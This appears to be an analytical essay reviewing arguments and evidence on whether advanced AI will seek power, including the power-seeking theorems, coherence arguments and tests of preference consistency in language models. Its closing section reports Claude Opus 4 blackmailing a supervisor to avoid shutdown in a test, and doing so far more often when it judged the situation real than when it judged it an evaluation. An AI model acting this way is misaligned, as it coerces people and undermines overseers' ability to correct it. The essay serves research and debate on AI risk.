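Many writers think catastrophic power-seeking is likely because developers might give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad points out that most wrong goals would not be wrong enough to lead to catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system would accept disempowering humanity only if it cared far too little about that harm, or wanted something else so much that nothing could outweigh that desire.

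Stuart Russell imagines a system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Actual cases are much milder. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks these examples are weak evidence about advanced systems, because they involve simple agents or goals written as crude formulas. Language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

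The answer shows that a model can recognise the mistake. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, since a model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation and insists that anyone who expects AI systems to lack either must argue for it. That is a fair demand of someone who claims that catastrophe is likely, but it does not establish that AI systems have moral motivation. A company would need to know that they do before putting such a system in charge of anything important.

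### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The theorem covers most ways of shuffling rewards between outcomes, so it might seem to avoid the earlier questions about particular goals.

He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorem concerns keeping options open, and in particular avoiding shutdown. In the argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance explains why people could not switch off a system that was trying to take over, but not why the system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer little argument for this. Avoiding shutdown has some connection to seeking power over people, since anyone who can switch an agent off limits its options. But an agent could stay on by copying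 itself to another computer or by being too useful to switch off, and neither requires power over humanity.

The objection about threat durability is that a threat matters less if developers can easily remove it. Suppose staying on leads to 99 possible final states and shutdown leads to one. A patient agent with randomly shuffled rewards then avoids shutdown 99 per cent of the time. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 9,801 states, the same agent enters it 99 per cent of the time.

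If the theorem predicts how real agents behave, developers could make them safe by adding a Dreamland. That may seem absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But then we can infer little from the number of states about what an agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways that might matter to an agent's goal, and that a running system can bring about more of those than a sleeping one. This is plausible, but it requires some knowledge of what AI systems care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require none.

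Thorstad's remaining objection, motivational inertness, is that shuffled versions of an agent's values have no influence on the agent. Someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her might value these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four numbers can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and 18 of these make a crime the best option. Adding more possible crimes would raise this share, but it would not make a decent person any more likely to commit one. Such a person lacks the shuffled values because upbringing and moral learning favour some values over others.

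This is a strong objection to treating a count of goals as a probability. It is less reassuring about AI systems, because it assumes that their training works somewhat like a decent upbringing. Turner and Tadepalli's point about flexible training methods is a reason to take other goals seriously, since developers may reward the wrong thing. How often that happens depends on the training, and neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady shows how often it does.

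### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow concedes much more to Bostrom than Thorstad does. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Gallow supposes that, without careful design, a superintelligent agent's desires would therefore be like a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

In this model, a number represents how much the agent desires each possible course of history. These numbers are random and independent, and they all have the same expected value and are symmetrically distributed around it. An agent with only two options is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. For example, it is as likely to prefer pausing to dismantle humanity as calculating more digits of π.

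Biases appear when there are more options or several choices in a row. The agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, and a certain outcome is more likely to have one than an uncertain option, whose value is an average over several possible outcomes. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, two others are coin flips between two outcomes, and all five outcomes are different. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, the agent picks the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each coin flip about 32 per cent.

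The agent also tends to keep its present desires. In Gallow's example, it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The probability comes out as follows, with every history valued by the agent's present desires and all the values drawn from the same distribution:

1. Let C be the value of changing its desires and getting a.
2. Let A and B be the values of keeping its desires and getting a or b. A can differ from C, because the agent may care whether its desires change.
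3. If the agent keeps its desires, it will take the better prize, so keeping them is worth the larger of A and B.
4. A, B and C are equally likely to be the largest. C is the largest a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

Similar reasoning implies a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose that each day an agent can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next day's prize. If the agent waits, it can still get the best of the later prizes, and today's prize is unlikely to be better than all of them.

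Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent, and considers the biases that do exist too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome. They make an option more likely than it would be if all options were equally likely, but it can still be improbable. For example, people asked to choose a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether the biases favour getting rid of people. Humans might fight back in unpredictable ways, so a plan to exterminate them could leave more to chance than a plan to spare them. A world without humans might also give the agent fewer choices.

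Gallow describes a case where a bias towards more choices leads an agent to risk its life. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game can last nine rounds, there are ten plans, and nine of them begin by playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play.

This depends on the agent valuing survival after three rounds quite differently from survival without playing. If it cares only about whether it is alive at the end, half of the possible desires favour the safe option and half favour playing until it dies. Random desires then give no reason to expect either roulette or self-preservation.

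A commenter on the 2023 draft of Gallow's paper objects that comparing complete plans misses what instrumental convergence is about, because very different plans can share a first step. The commenter imagines an agent that has a million steps and can change some quantity by 0.01 at each one. If it spends the first step improving its technology, it can change the quantity by 0.1 at every later step. An agent maximizing the quantity would get 10,000 units without the technology and almost 100,000 with it.

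Gallow answered that plans of this kind are more numerous but also less predictable, and that it was hard to know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a version in which the number of actions stays the same and nothing is uncertain, so that neither bias applies. The result then depends on how we draw the desires. If the value of each history is independent of the others, an agent is as likely to prefer 10,000 units to 100,000 as the reverse, and the technology has no special appeal. Other commenters thought independence was unrealistic because similar worlds should have similar values.

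They seem to be right about any goal that developers would choose or training would be likely to produce. Gallow's result shows what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires, which is less than Bostrom claimed. We can predict more if we assume that desires follow a pattern, but then we have to defend that assumption. This fits Gallow's conclusion that we need empirical work on what future AI systems will want.

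### When power is comparable

Tarsney also models an agent with random goals but rescues more of Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney measures power by the outcomes an agent could bring about from its situation and the probabilities it could give them. The model makes fewer assumptions than Gallow's about how the goals arise. Swapping the values of any two outcomes produces an equally likely goal, no goal is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The results depend on how situation X compares with situation Y:

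| How X compares with Y | Probability that the agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X allows everything Y does, and more | Above ½ |
| X extends what Y allows in every direction | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | At least ½ |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Above ½ |

Survival roughly fits the first two rows, because a dead agent has no options left, while a living one could still get much the same result as dying by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second row if they improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. In those cases an agent would even accept some risk to improve its position. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so few fit the table exactly.

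No complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose, and Tarsney proves this with two situations. With ten possible outcomes, they work like this:

- In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, and each of the rest has a probability of 1/12.

An agent may have to choose between ruling out one outcome and making one outcome more likely. If it is happy with every outcome except one, it should rule that one out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a 92 per cent chance if it makes an outcome it likes more likely. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 25 per cent chance of getting it by making it more likely, but only 11 per cent by ruling out another. Which option gives more useful power depends on whether the agent is easy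 or hard to please, so we cannot say which one a random agent will probably choose without knowing more about its goals.

The difficulty disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No option can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, however easy or hard it is to please. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. How much the agent would risk for it depends on its alternatives. If absolute power is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, an agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 does better to make the attempt whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent, while an agent whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent.

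Tarsney's results therefore apply mainly to systems that could overpower everyone else, and much less to systems in a world like today's, where many rivals make seeking power risky. They also don't show that more power for one agent means less for others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to come into conflict.

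### Why some people remain concerned

Moral scruples like Thorstad's about bank robbery restrain only those who have them. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that seeking power need not lead to destruction. A state may want more power and still care somewhat about people in other countries. But states also leave each other alone because they fear retaliation, and humans could not threaten a vastly stronger AI system in the same way, so its restraint would have to come entirely from its values.

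Cappelen and colleagues add that circumstances could make power more attractive to AI systems. People might constantly delete and replace the systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system seeks power and survival, a 40 per cent chance that people treat it very badly, and a 30 per cent chance that catastrophe follows if both happen. The overall risk is then 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Cappelen and colleagues don't need to prove that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. They use instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to lower their confidence in alignment by a few percentage points.

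The values that restrain an AI system need not resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that rejecting opportunities to go rogue matters most, even if the system's reasons are strange to us. This is a demanding standard, because the system must meet it in every dangerous situation it actually encounters. Training could also undermine this restraint. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if developers penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may reward systems for seeking power discreetly, because power often helps produce rewarded results.

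Another reply is that AI systems' desires won't be random. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* suggests that developers will try to give systems goals like their own, and that training on human writing will also make systems' goals more like ours. Power is useful for many human goals. It would not help some of the agents Gallow uses as counterexamples, such as one that wants only to die and can do so at once, but few developers would build such agents. The reply is stronger against Gallow's model than against Thorstad, because developers who give a system human ambitions may also give it human scruples.

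*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assumptions about how goals are distributed. It treats humans' ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal, and derives an incentive to reduce that disadvantage. But it concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive, without its size, does not tell us what an agent will do.

The biases Gallow describes can become large when there are many options. In the example about keeping desires, there were two prizes and the agent kept its desires two-thirds of the time. With 100 prizes, and new desires that would still lead it to one particular prize, the same reasoning gives 100/101, or about 99 per cent. An agent that could wait for 100 later prizes would pass up today's just as often. This is compatible with Gallow's example about choosing a number, because any particular plan can remain very improbable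 even when nearly all the likely plans have something in common, such as keeping the agent's present desires. Gallow agrees that such an agent might resist being switched off for modification, but showing that it would harm people on a large scale to prevent this would take a further argument.

### What limited rationality changes

These arguments concern agents that reason perfectly or nearly so. An agent that reasons less well may not notice that it could gain power, or may misjudge how to do so. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also considers "messy" agents, a term from Carlsmith, whose behaviour comes from many competing habits and impulses instead of a single goal. Such an agent could be superhuman at its usual work yet never take a useful option outside it.

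But weaker reasoning can also remove a reason for restraint. The employee in Carlsmith's example stayed honest because theft was worth −3 to her and her job was worth 10. If she wrongly believes that her chance of success is 80 per cent instead of 50, theft seems worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−20) − 8 = 12, so she steals even though her values haven't changed. If she fails, she may still do a lot of damage first.

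This kind of mistake becomes more likely as an agent considers more plans. Suppose every available scheme for gaining power is really worth −3, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. It will overrate a single scheme by enough to prefer it to its job only 0.5 per cent of the time. If it considers 100 schemes with independent errors, at least one will look better than the job 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 schemes, the figure is over 99 per cent. In practice, an agent would probably make similar errors about similar schemes, which would reduce these figures, and a careful agent would distrust an estimate that looked too good. Even so, an agent that is good at inventing plans and bad at judging them could be more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

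Limited foresight can also make good values ineffective. Someone who cares about other people refrains from robbing a bank because the harm is obvious. An AI system with the same concern might take over computers it needs for a project without realising that a hospital depends on them. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new surroundings by cutting them down too fast. An agent that valued next year's harvest but looked only a few steps ahead could do the same.

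In his 2024 paper, Thorstad complains that arguments for catastrophe often assume a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Simon expected machines to be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others, which makes this combination less strange. But it is hard to see how such a system could take over permanently, at least if it acted alone. To keep control against human opposition, it would have to predict how people would respond over a long period, and a system that could do this would be unlikely to overlook the harm it was doing to them. If it understood the harm and did not care, the fault would lie in its values. Errors of judgement more easily explain reckless attempts to gain power, and serious harm along the way, than lasting control over humanity.

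## Whether partly rational systems become more rational

Poor judgement makes it harder for an AI system to gain lasting control over humanity, but this is reassuring only if AI systems keep that flaw. If they tend to lose it as they become more capable, the limits of present systems are a poor guide to future ones.

Whether partly rational systems become more rational matters more to some of the four views than to others. Omohundro, who worries about even crude agents, expects them to become more rational. People who look for specific capacities need to know whether a system that lacks one will acquire it. The forecast that capable systems will fail incoherently would be wrong if coherence rose with capability. The question matters least to Thorstad and Gallow, since a more rational agent with harmless desires would only get better at satisfying them.

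### A money pump with three goods

The case for instability starts from the money pump, in which a trader profits from preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose an agent owns a lamp and €12. It prefers a clock to the lamp, a vase to the clock, and the lamp to the vase, and it will pay €1 to swap something for a thing it prefers. A trader offers it three swaps:

| Swap | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Money left |
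|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp and €1 | Clock | €11 |
| 2 | Clock and €1 | Vase | €10 |
| 3 | Vase and €1 | Lamp | €9 |

The agent owns the lamp again but is €3 poorer. After four rounds it has no money left, although it got what it preferred in every trade.

A consistent ranking protects an agent from this. Suppose it values the goods at l, c and v, and will pay at most the difference in value for each swap. The most it would pay for a full round is then:

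(c − l) + (v − c) + (l − v) = 0

In at least one swap in the round, the system gets something no better than what it gives up, so it will not pay for that swap and may demand compensation.

An agent that notices its losses has a reason to change, whatever it wants the money for. In 2007 Omohundro argued that a system able to modify itself would repair the flaws behind such losses until it maximised expected utility. The agent in the example would only have to reverse one preference, such as the one for the lamp over the vase, to stop losing money.

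Training and markets could also make an agent more rational, even if it doesn't notice its own inconsistencies. Suppose two trading programs perform equally well, except that one loses 1 per cent of its capital each week through inconsistent trades. After two years it will have about 35 per cent as much capital as the other, and its owner will probably replace it. Developers also try to remove mistakes that hurt performance, and increasingly use AI systems to do so.

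### Krueger's convergent rationality thesis

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger named the general idea the "convergent rationality thesis". It holds roughly that unlimited growth in an AI system's capabilities drives unlimited growth in its rationality. Krueger suspected that many disagreements about AI safety stem from whether people believe this.

He gave the example of an agent that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about its surroundings. Such an agent may pursue a goal very competently without being highly rational. According to the thesis, given enough computing power and experience, it will tend to widen that range, perhaps by acquiring resources and eventually by modifying itself. A system that its developers did not design as an agent might likewise come to treat itself as one, which would defeat any safety plan that relied on not building agents.

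A newsletter writer who discussed the thesis with Krueger thought the best argument for it was that training may produce a program that does its own planning, even if nobody asked for one. On a complex enough task, such a program may be the simplest one that does well. The writer also expected people to build goal-directed systems on purpose, to help them reach their goals. Krueger meant his thesis to be separate from that prediction, but if the prediction is right, systems will become more goal-directed whether or not the thesis is true.

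Krueger rejected the wording that systems "must" become more rational, and said the thesis was not yet precise enough to simply agree or disagree with. He also thought AI systems could be dangerous even if the thesis were false. A system with lasting flaws could still outmanoeuvre people if it thought much faster than they do and was very good at strategy. An agent that always cared about only the next million years would have preferences that shifted as time passed, which seems irrational, yet it could be extremely competent.

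### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Many writers on AI safety have made the stronger claim that only an agent that maximises expected utility can avoid choices that are bad by its own standards. They expect advanced systems to avoid such choices, and infer that these systems will be maximisers. People call this a coherence argument and often say that "coherence theorems" support it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent acts like a maximiser, but it does not show what happens to agents that break them. Agents with cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, can be exploited by money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off. Money pumps are much less effective against agents that break another of the conditions because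 they cannot compare some pairs of options.

Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because someone who valued the two exactly equally would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

No utility function can represent these attitudes. A utility maximiser with no preference between the egg and the album must give them the same utility. If it also has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, those two must have the same utility too. The egg would then have the same utility as the egg with a dollar, but the person prefers the egg with a dollar.

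A trader might try to exploit the gap as follows:

1. The person owns the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange for both. The person has no preference, so they may accept.
2. The trader offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The person again has no preference and may accept.
3. The person now has the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what they started with.

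The person can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't require them to act against a preference, because they never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits such gaps, as long as its preferences contain no cycles, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

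One critic replied with a short proof that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences must have no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without cyclic preferences is not necessarily a maximiser. Other critics thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, but that objection is about the label and does not affect the argument about incomplete preferences.

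The argument has limits when the agent is only partly rational. The agent can follow the rule only if it remembers what it has turned down. After the first swap, it also acts as if the album were worth more than the egg alone, so an observer who saw only this series of trades could not tell it from a maximiser. Thornley and his first critic agree that anyone who expects dangerous goal pursuit needs some further reason to think that AI systems will have goals at all.

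### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

The philosopher Adam Bales asks whether advanced AI systems would bother to make themselves unexploitable. Successful organisations often don't. Suppose a company's three-member board chooses between plans X, Y and Z by majority vote. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards all over the world use majority voting, and their companies survive in competitive markets.

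A circular preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to offer. Someone who wants to cheat an AI system also has easier methods, such as giving it false information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. The work needed to remove every inconsistency might do more good elsewhere, for instance in teaching the system about financial markets.

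Bales also finds a problem with self-repair. Suppose the agent that owns the lamp designs a successor that ranks the vase first, the clock second and the lamp third. The successor will pay to swap a lamp for a vase, which the original agent considers worse. Whichever preference the original agent reverses, its successor will sometimes spend money against its wishes. The legal scholar Peter Salib, a co-author of AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), argues more broadly that a rational AI system may not want to build a more powerful version of itself, because it cannot be sure that the new version will share its goals.

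These considerations are stronger reasons to doubt that AI systems will become perfectly consistent than to doubt that they will become more consistent. An agent that trades with people all day may lose more by keeping cyclic preferences than by giving one of them up. Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face. Many rarely tested flaws would remain.

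Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that any behaviour fits some goal, so even a perfect maximiser could do almost anything. The owner of the lamp might want a clock at noon, a vase at one o'clock and a lamp at two, and be happy to pay €3 for the variety. Bales concludes that to predict anything, we have to say what sort of things the agent cares about. This is easier for some systems than for others. If a company tells a trading agent to finish the day with as much money as possible, three swaps that lose €3 are plainly a failure.

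### How strong the pressure is

Even if every pressure on AI systems favours rationality, these pressures may be too weak to matter. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that we know neither how strong they are nor how goal-directed a system has to be before it causes a disaster. Some invented numbers show how much the time until danger depends on these two unknowns. If each generation of models loses a tenth of its remaining inconsistency, and danger begins when half of the original inconsistency has gone, danger begins after seven generations. If each generation loses only 1 per cent, it takes 69. But if danger begins when just a tenth of the original inconsistency has gone, the slower rate takes only 11.

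Grace describes machines that push towards an outcome without maximising anything. Such a machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would work reliably in familiar surroundings, but it would not look for new ways to get houses tidy. It also would not become more consistent by itself, unless some of its rules led it to examine and change its own rules.

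An agent that does try to repair itself may fail. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so the cycle remains. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones.

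Customers may not want maximisers either. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, its users will have a reason to choose a less goal-directed system. Grace grants that this won't fully restrain them, because some of the damage will fall on others. A company might therefore choose a more goal-directed system than is good for society.

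This argument is a good reason not to treat a tendency to become more rational as a forecast, but dangerous goal pursuit may not require much rationality. Grace thinks people may not have got very far towards being maximisers, yet already resemble them enough to be alarming. Measuring real systems could at least narrow the estimates of how quickly their rationality changes.

### Whether larger models choose more consistently

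The main evidence that language models are becoming more consistent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and looked for the utilities that explained them best. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and some noise σ:

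probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability, which is ½ when the two averages are equal.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. The utility these models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

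One trend in the same study was towards less rational choices. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. Larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better, in which a payment's value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. The researchers emphasise that this kind of discounting gives the distant future considerable weight, but it also makes preferences change as a date approaches. A trader could charge such a model a fee to switch to the later of two distant payments, and another to switch back when the earlier one fell due.

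Later researchers have questioned the consistency itself. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles. The team separated the results by severity and order of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 60 per cent of the sets, the model's usual choices fitted a single ranking. By Manheim's method of counting, random choices would do so only about 0.24 per cent of the time. But only 13 per cent of the sets fitted a ranking firmly, meaning the model made the expected choice at least nine times in ten.

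Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have neat and very similar rankings. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the sets that were averaged. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

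Mazeika and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over the two orders in which a pair of options can be listed. Averaging helps to show what a model prefers apart from its bias towards one position, but it is less suitable for testing whether someone could exploit the model. If a model favours whatever comes first, a trader can list the new item first in every offer and collect a fee for each swap, even if the model's average preferences are consistent.

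Averaging can also hide several rankings inside one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain how seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If it could, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

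The rule assumes equal noise for every option. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows unequal noise, so it can explain some violations, but not a cycle of majority choices like the one in the car example. Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much like those of the members of Bales's board. The number of rankings did not follow a simple pattern. For example, Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking on three of the tasks but about three on jokes. The study doesn't show whether a model would keep to one ranking throughout a long task, which matters more for sustained goal pursuit than whether it switches between separate questions.

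How consistent a model is depends heavily on what it is choosing between. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier team had GPT-3.5 divide simple budgets between two goods, and it scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect consistency. It wasted less than about 0.3 per cent of its budget and did better than people in similar experiments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with a stated return and risk. The models' choices contained no cycles or almost none. But a model could value an investment differently when it was moved to another place in the list or when a clearly worse third investment was added.

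Models do worse when they have to judge what something is worth to a person. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version. A high score on simple budgets is therefore weak evidence that a system has consistent goals in general.

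### Size, reasoning and maximising

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the most direct test of whether larger models are more consistent. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, which gave 100 "ladders" of seven steps. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved version to A, and A to B, but B to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle.

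The researchers counted how often a model's preference for a ladder statement never fell as the statement improved. The average over 16 versions of models was 59.5 per cent. The table gives the results for six models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
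| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most consistent, and reasoning improved consistency more than size did. Ajayi and colleagues note that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

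Most models responded in the right direction overall, but the measure counts even one small dip in seven steps as a failure. The measure can also be too generous, because a model passes if it always makes the same choice regardless of the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its preferences hardly changed from one step to the next. The figures are therefore more useful as evidence that scores don't simply rise with model size than for ranking the models.

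*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four conditions for maximising expected utility, and also found that models that reasoned before answering met them more often. In simple gambles, these models tended to choose the option with the higher expected value by default. For example, they would usually take a 10 per cent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5.

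This is the best sign so far that developers make models more rational as a by-product of making them more capable, but it has limits. The small model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, even when the expected value was the same. It never gambled if a prompt told it to feel even mild fear. A model can also answer consistently without being consistently right, and Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less coherent when they reasoned for longer.

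Choosing the better gamble is also very different from trying to maximise something in the world. The AI Frontiers essay observed in May 2025 that language models had become excellent reasoners without becoming maximisers of any kind. It attributes this to the models having learned to reason mostly by imitating people. It warns that newer models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as game-playing programs do, and that this could make them less like people. The observation is evidence against a rapid and automatic change, but it concerns models that learned mainly by imitation.

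### Consistent preferences that do not guide action

A model could have perfectly consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The resulting utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won, and varied whether the model ranked that outcome high or low.

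Judges who did not know about the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. When the prompt instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

The models may not have treated the promises as real, and a real opportunity to get a preferred outcome might affect them more. Even so, Zhou and Ackerman's results weaken the case for inferring goal pursuit from consistent answers. If models' answers do become more consistent, their behaviour could still change little.

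### Measurements over successive models

These studies used different models, questions and definitions, so comparing them cannot establish a trend. To test for one, researchers could give the same kinds of choices to each new model from one developer, with reasoning switched on and off, and report the results for each wording and order separately. They would need new questions each time, in case the developer had trained on the old ones. If preference cycles and reversals became steadily rarer across many topics, that would support convergence towards rationality.

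A better test would give an agent a budget for a long task and let a trader try to exploit its circular preferences. The trader could offer to swap one lamp for another, charging a fee each time. If the agent stopped trading after losing €3, researchers could try other goods about which its preferences were also circular. An agent that had repaired the general flaw would refuse these trades too, while one that had only fixed its preferences among lamps would start losing money again. Varying the fee would test Bales's suggestion that agents mainly get rid of the flaws that leave them worse off.

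Thornley's agents need a different test. Researchers could give an agent the choice between the egg alone and the album twice, first as an isolated choice and then after the agent has given up the egg plus a dollar. A maximiser that cares only about what it ends up with has the same preference both times. An agent with a preferential gap might choose either the first time, but should always keep the album the second time.

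To test Krueger's thesis, researchers could let agents edit their own instructions, or the training data for a successor, and see whether they remove inconsistencies without being asked. If more capable agents did this more often, that would support the thesis. Repeating Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with each new model would show whether preferences were beginning to affect work. These experiments would not locate Grace's bar, because researchers would also need to know how consistent an agent is when it starts to seek power. They can learn that only by giving an agent the opportunity to seek it.

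## Whether current models seek instrumental goals in tests

Researchers can give an AI agent an opportunity to avoid shutdown, take resources or get around a restriction, and record what it does. An agent may take the opportunity for other reasons, so its behavior supports the argument about rational agents only if it acted because doing so helped with some goal.

### Ruling out other explanations

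Ambiguous instructions are one such reason. An agent may be told to finish a job and also to accept shutdown, without being told which instruction takes priority.

Models that appear to seek instrumental goals in tests may be role-playing. In one experiment, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair, but it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation.

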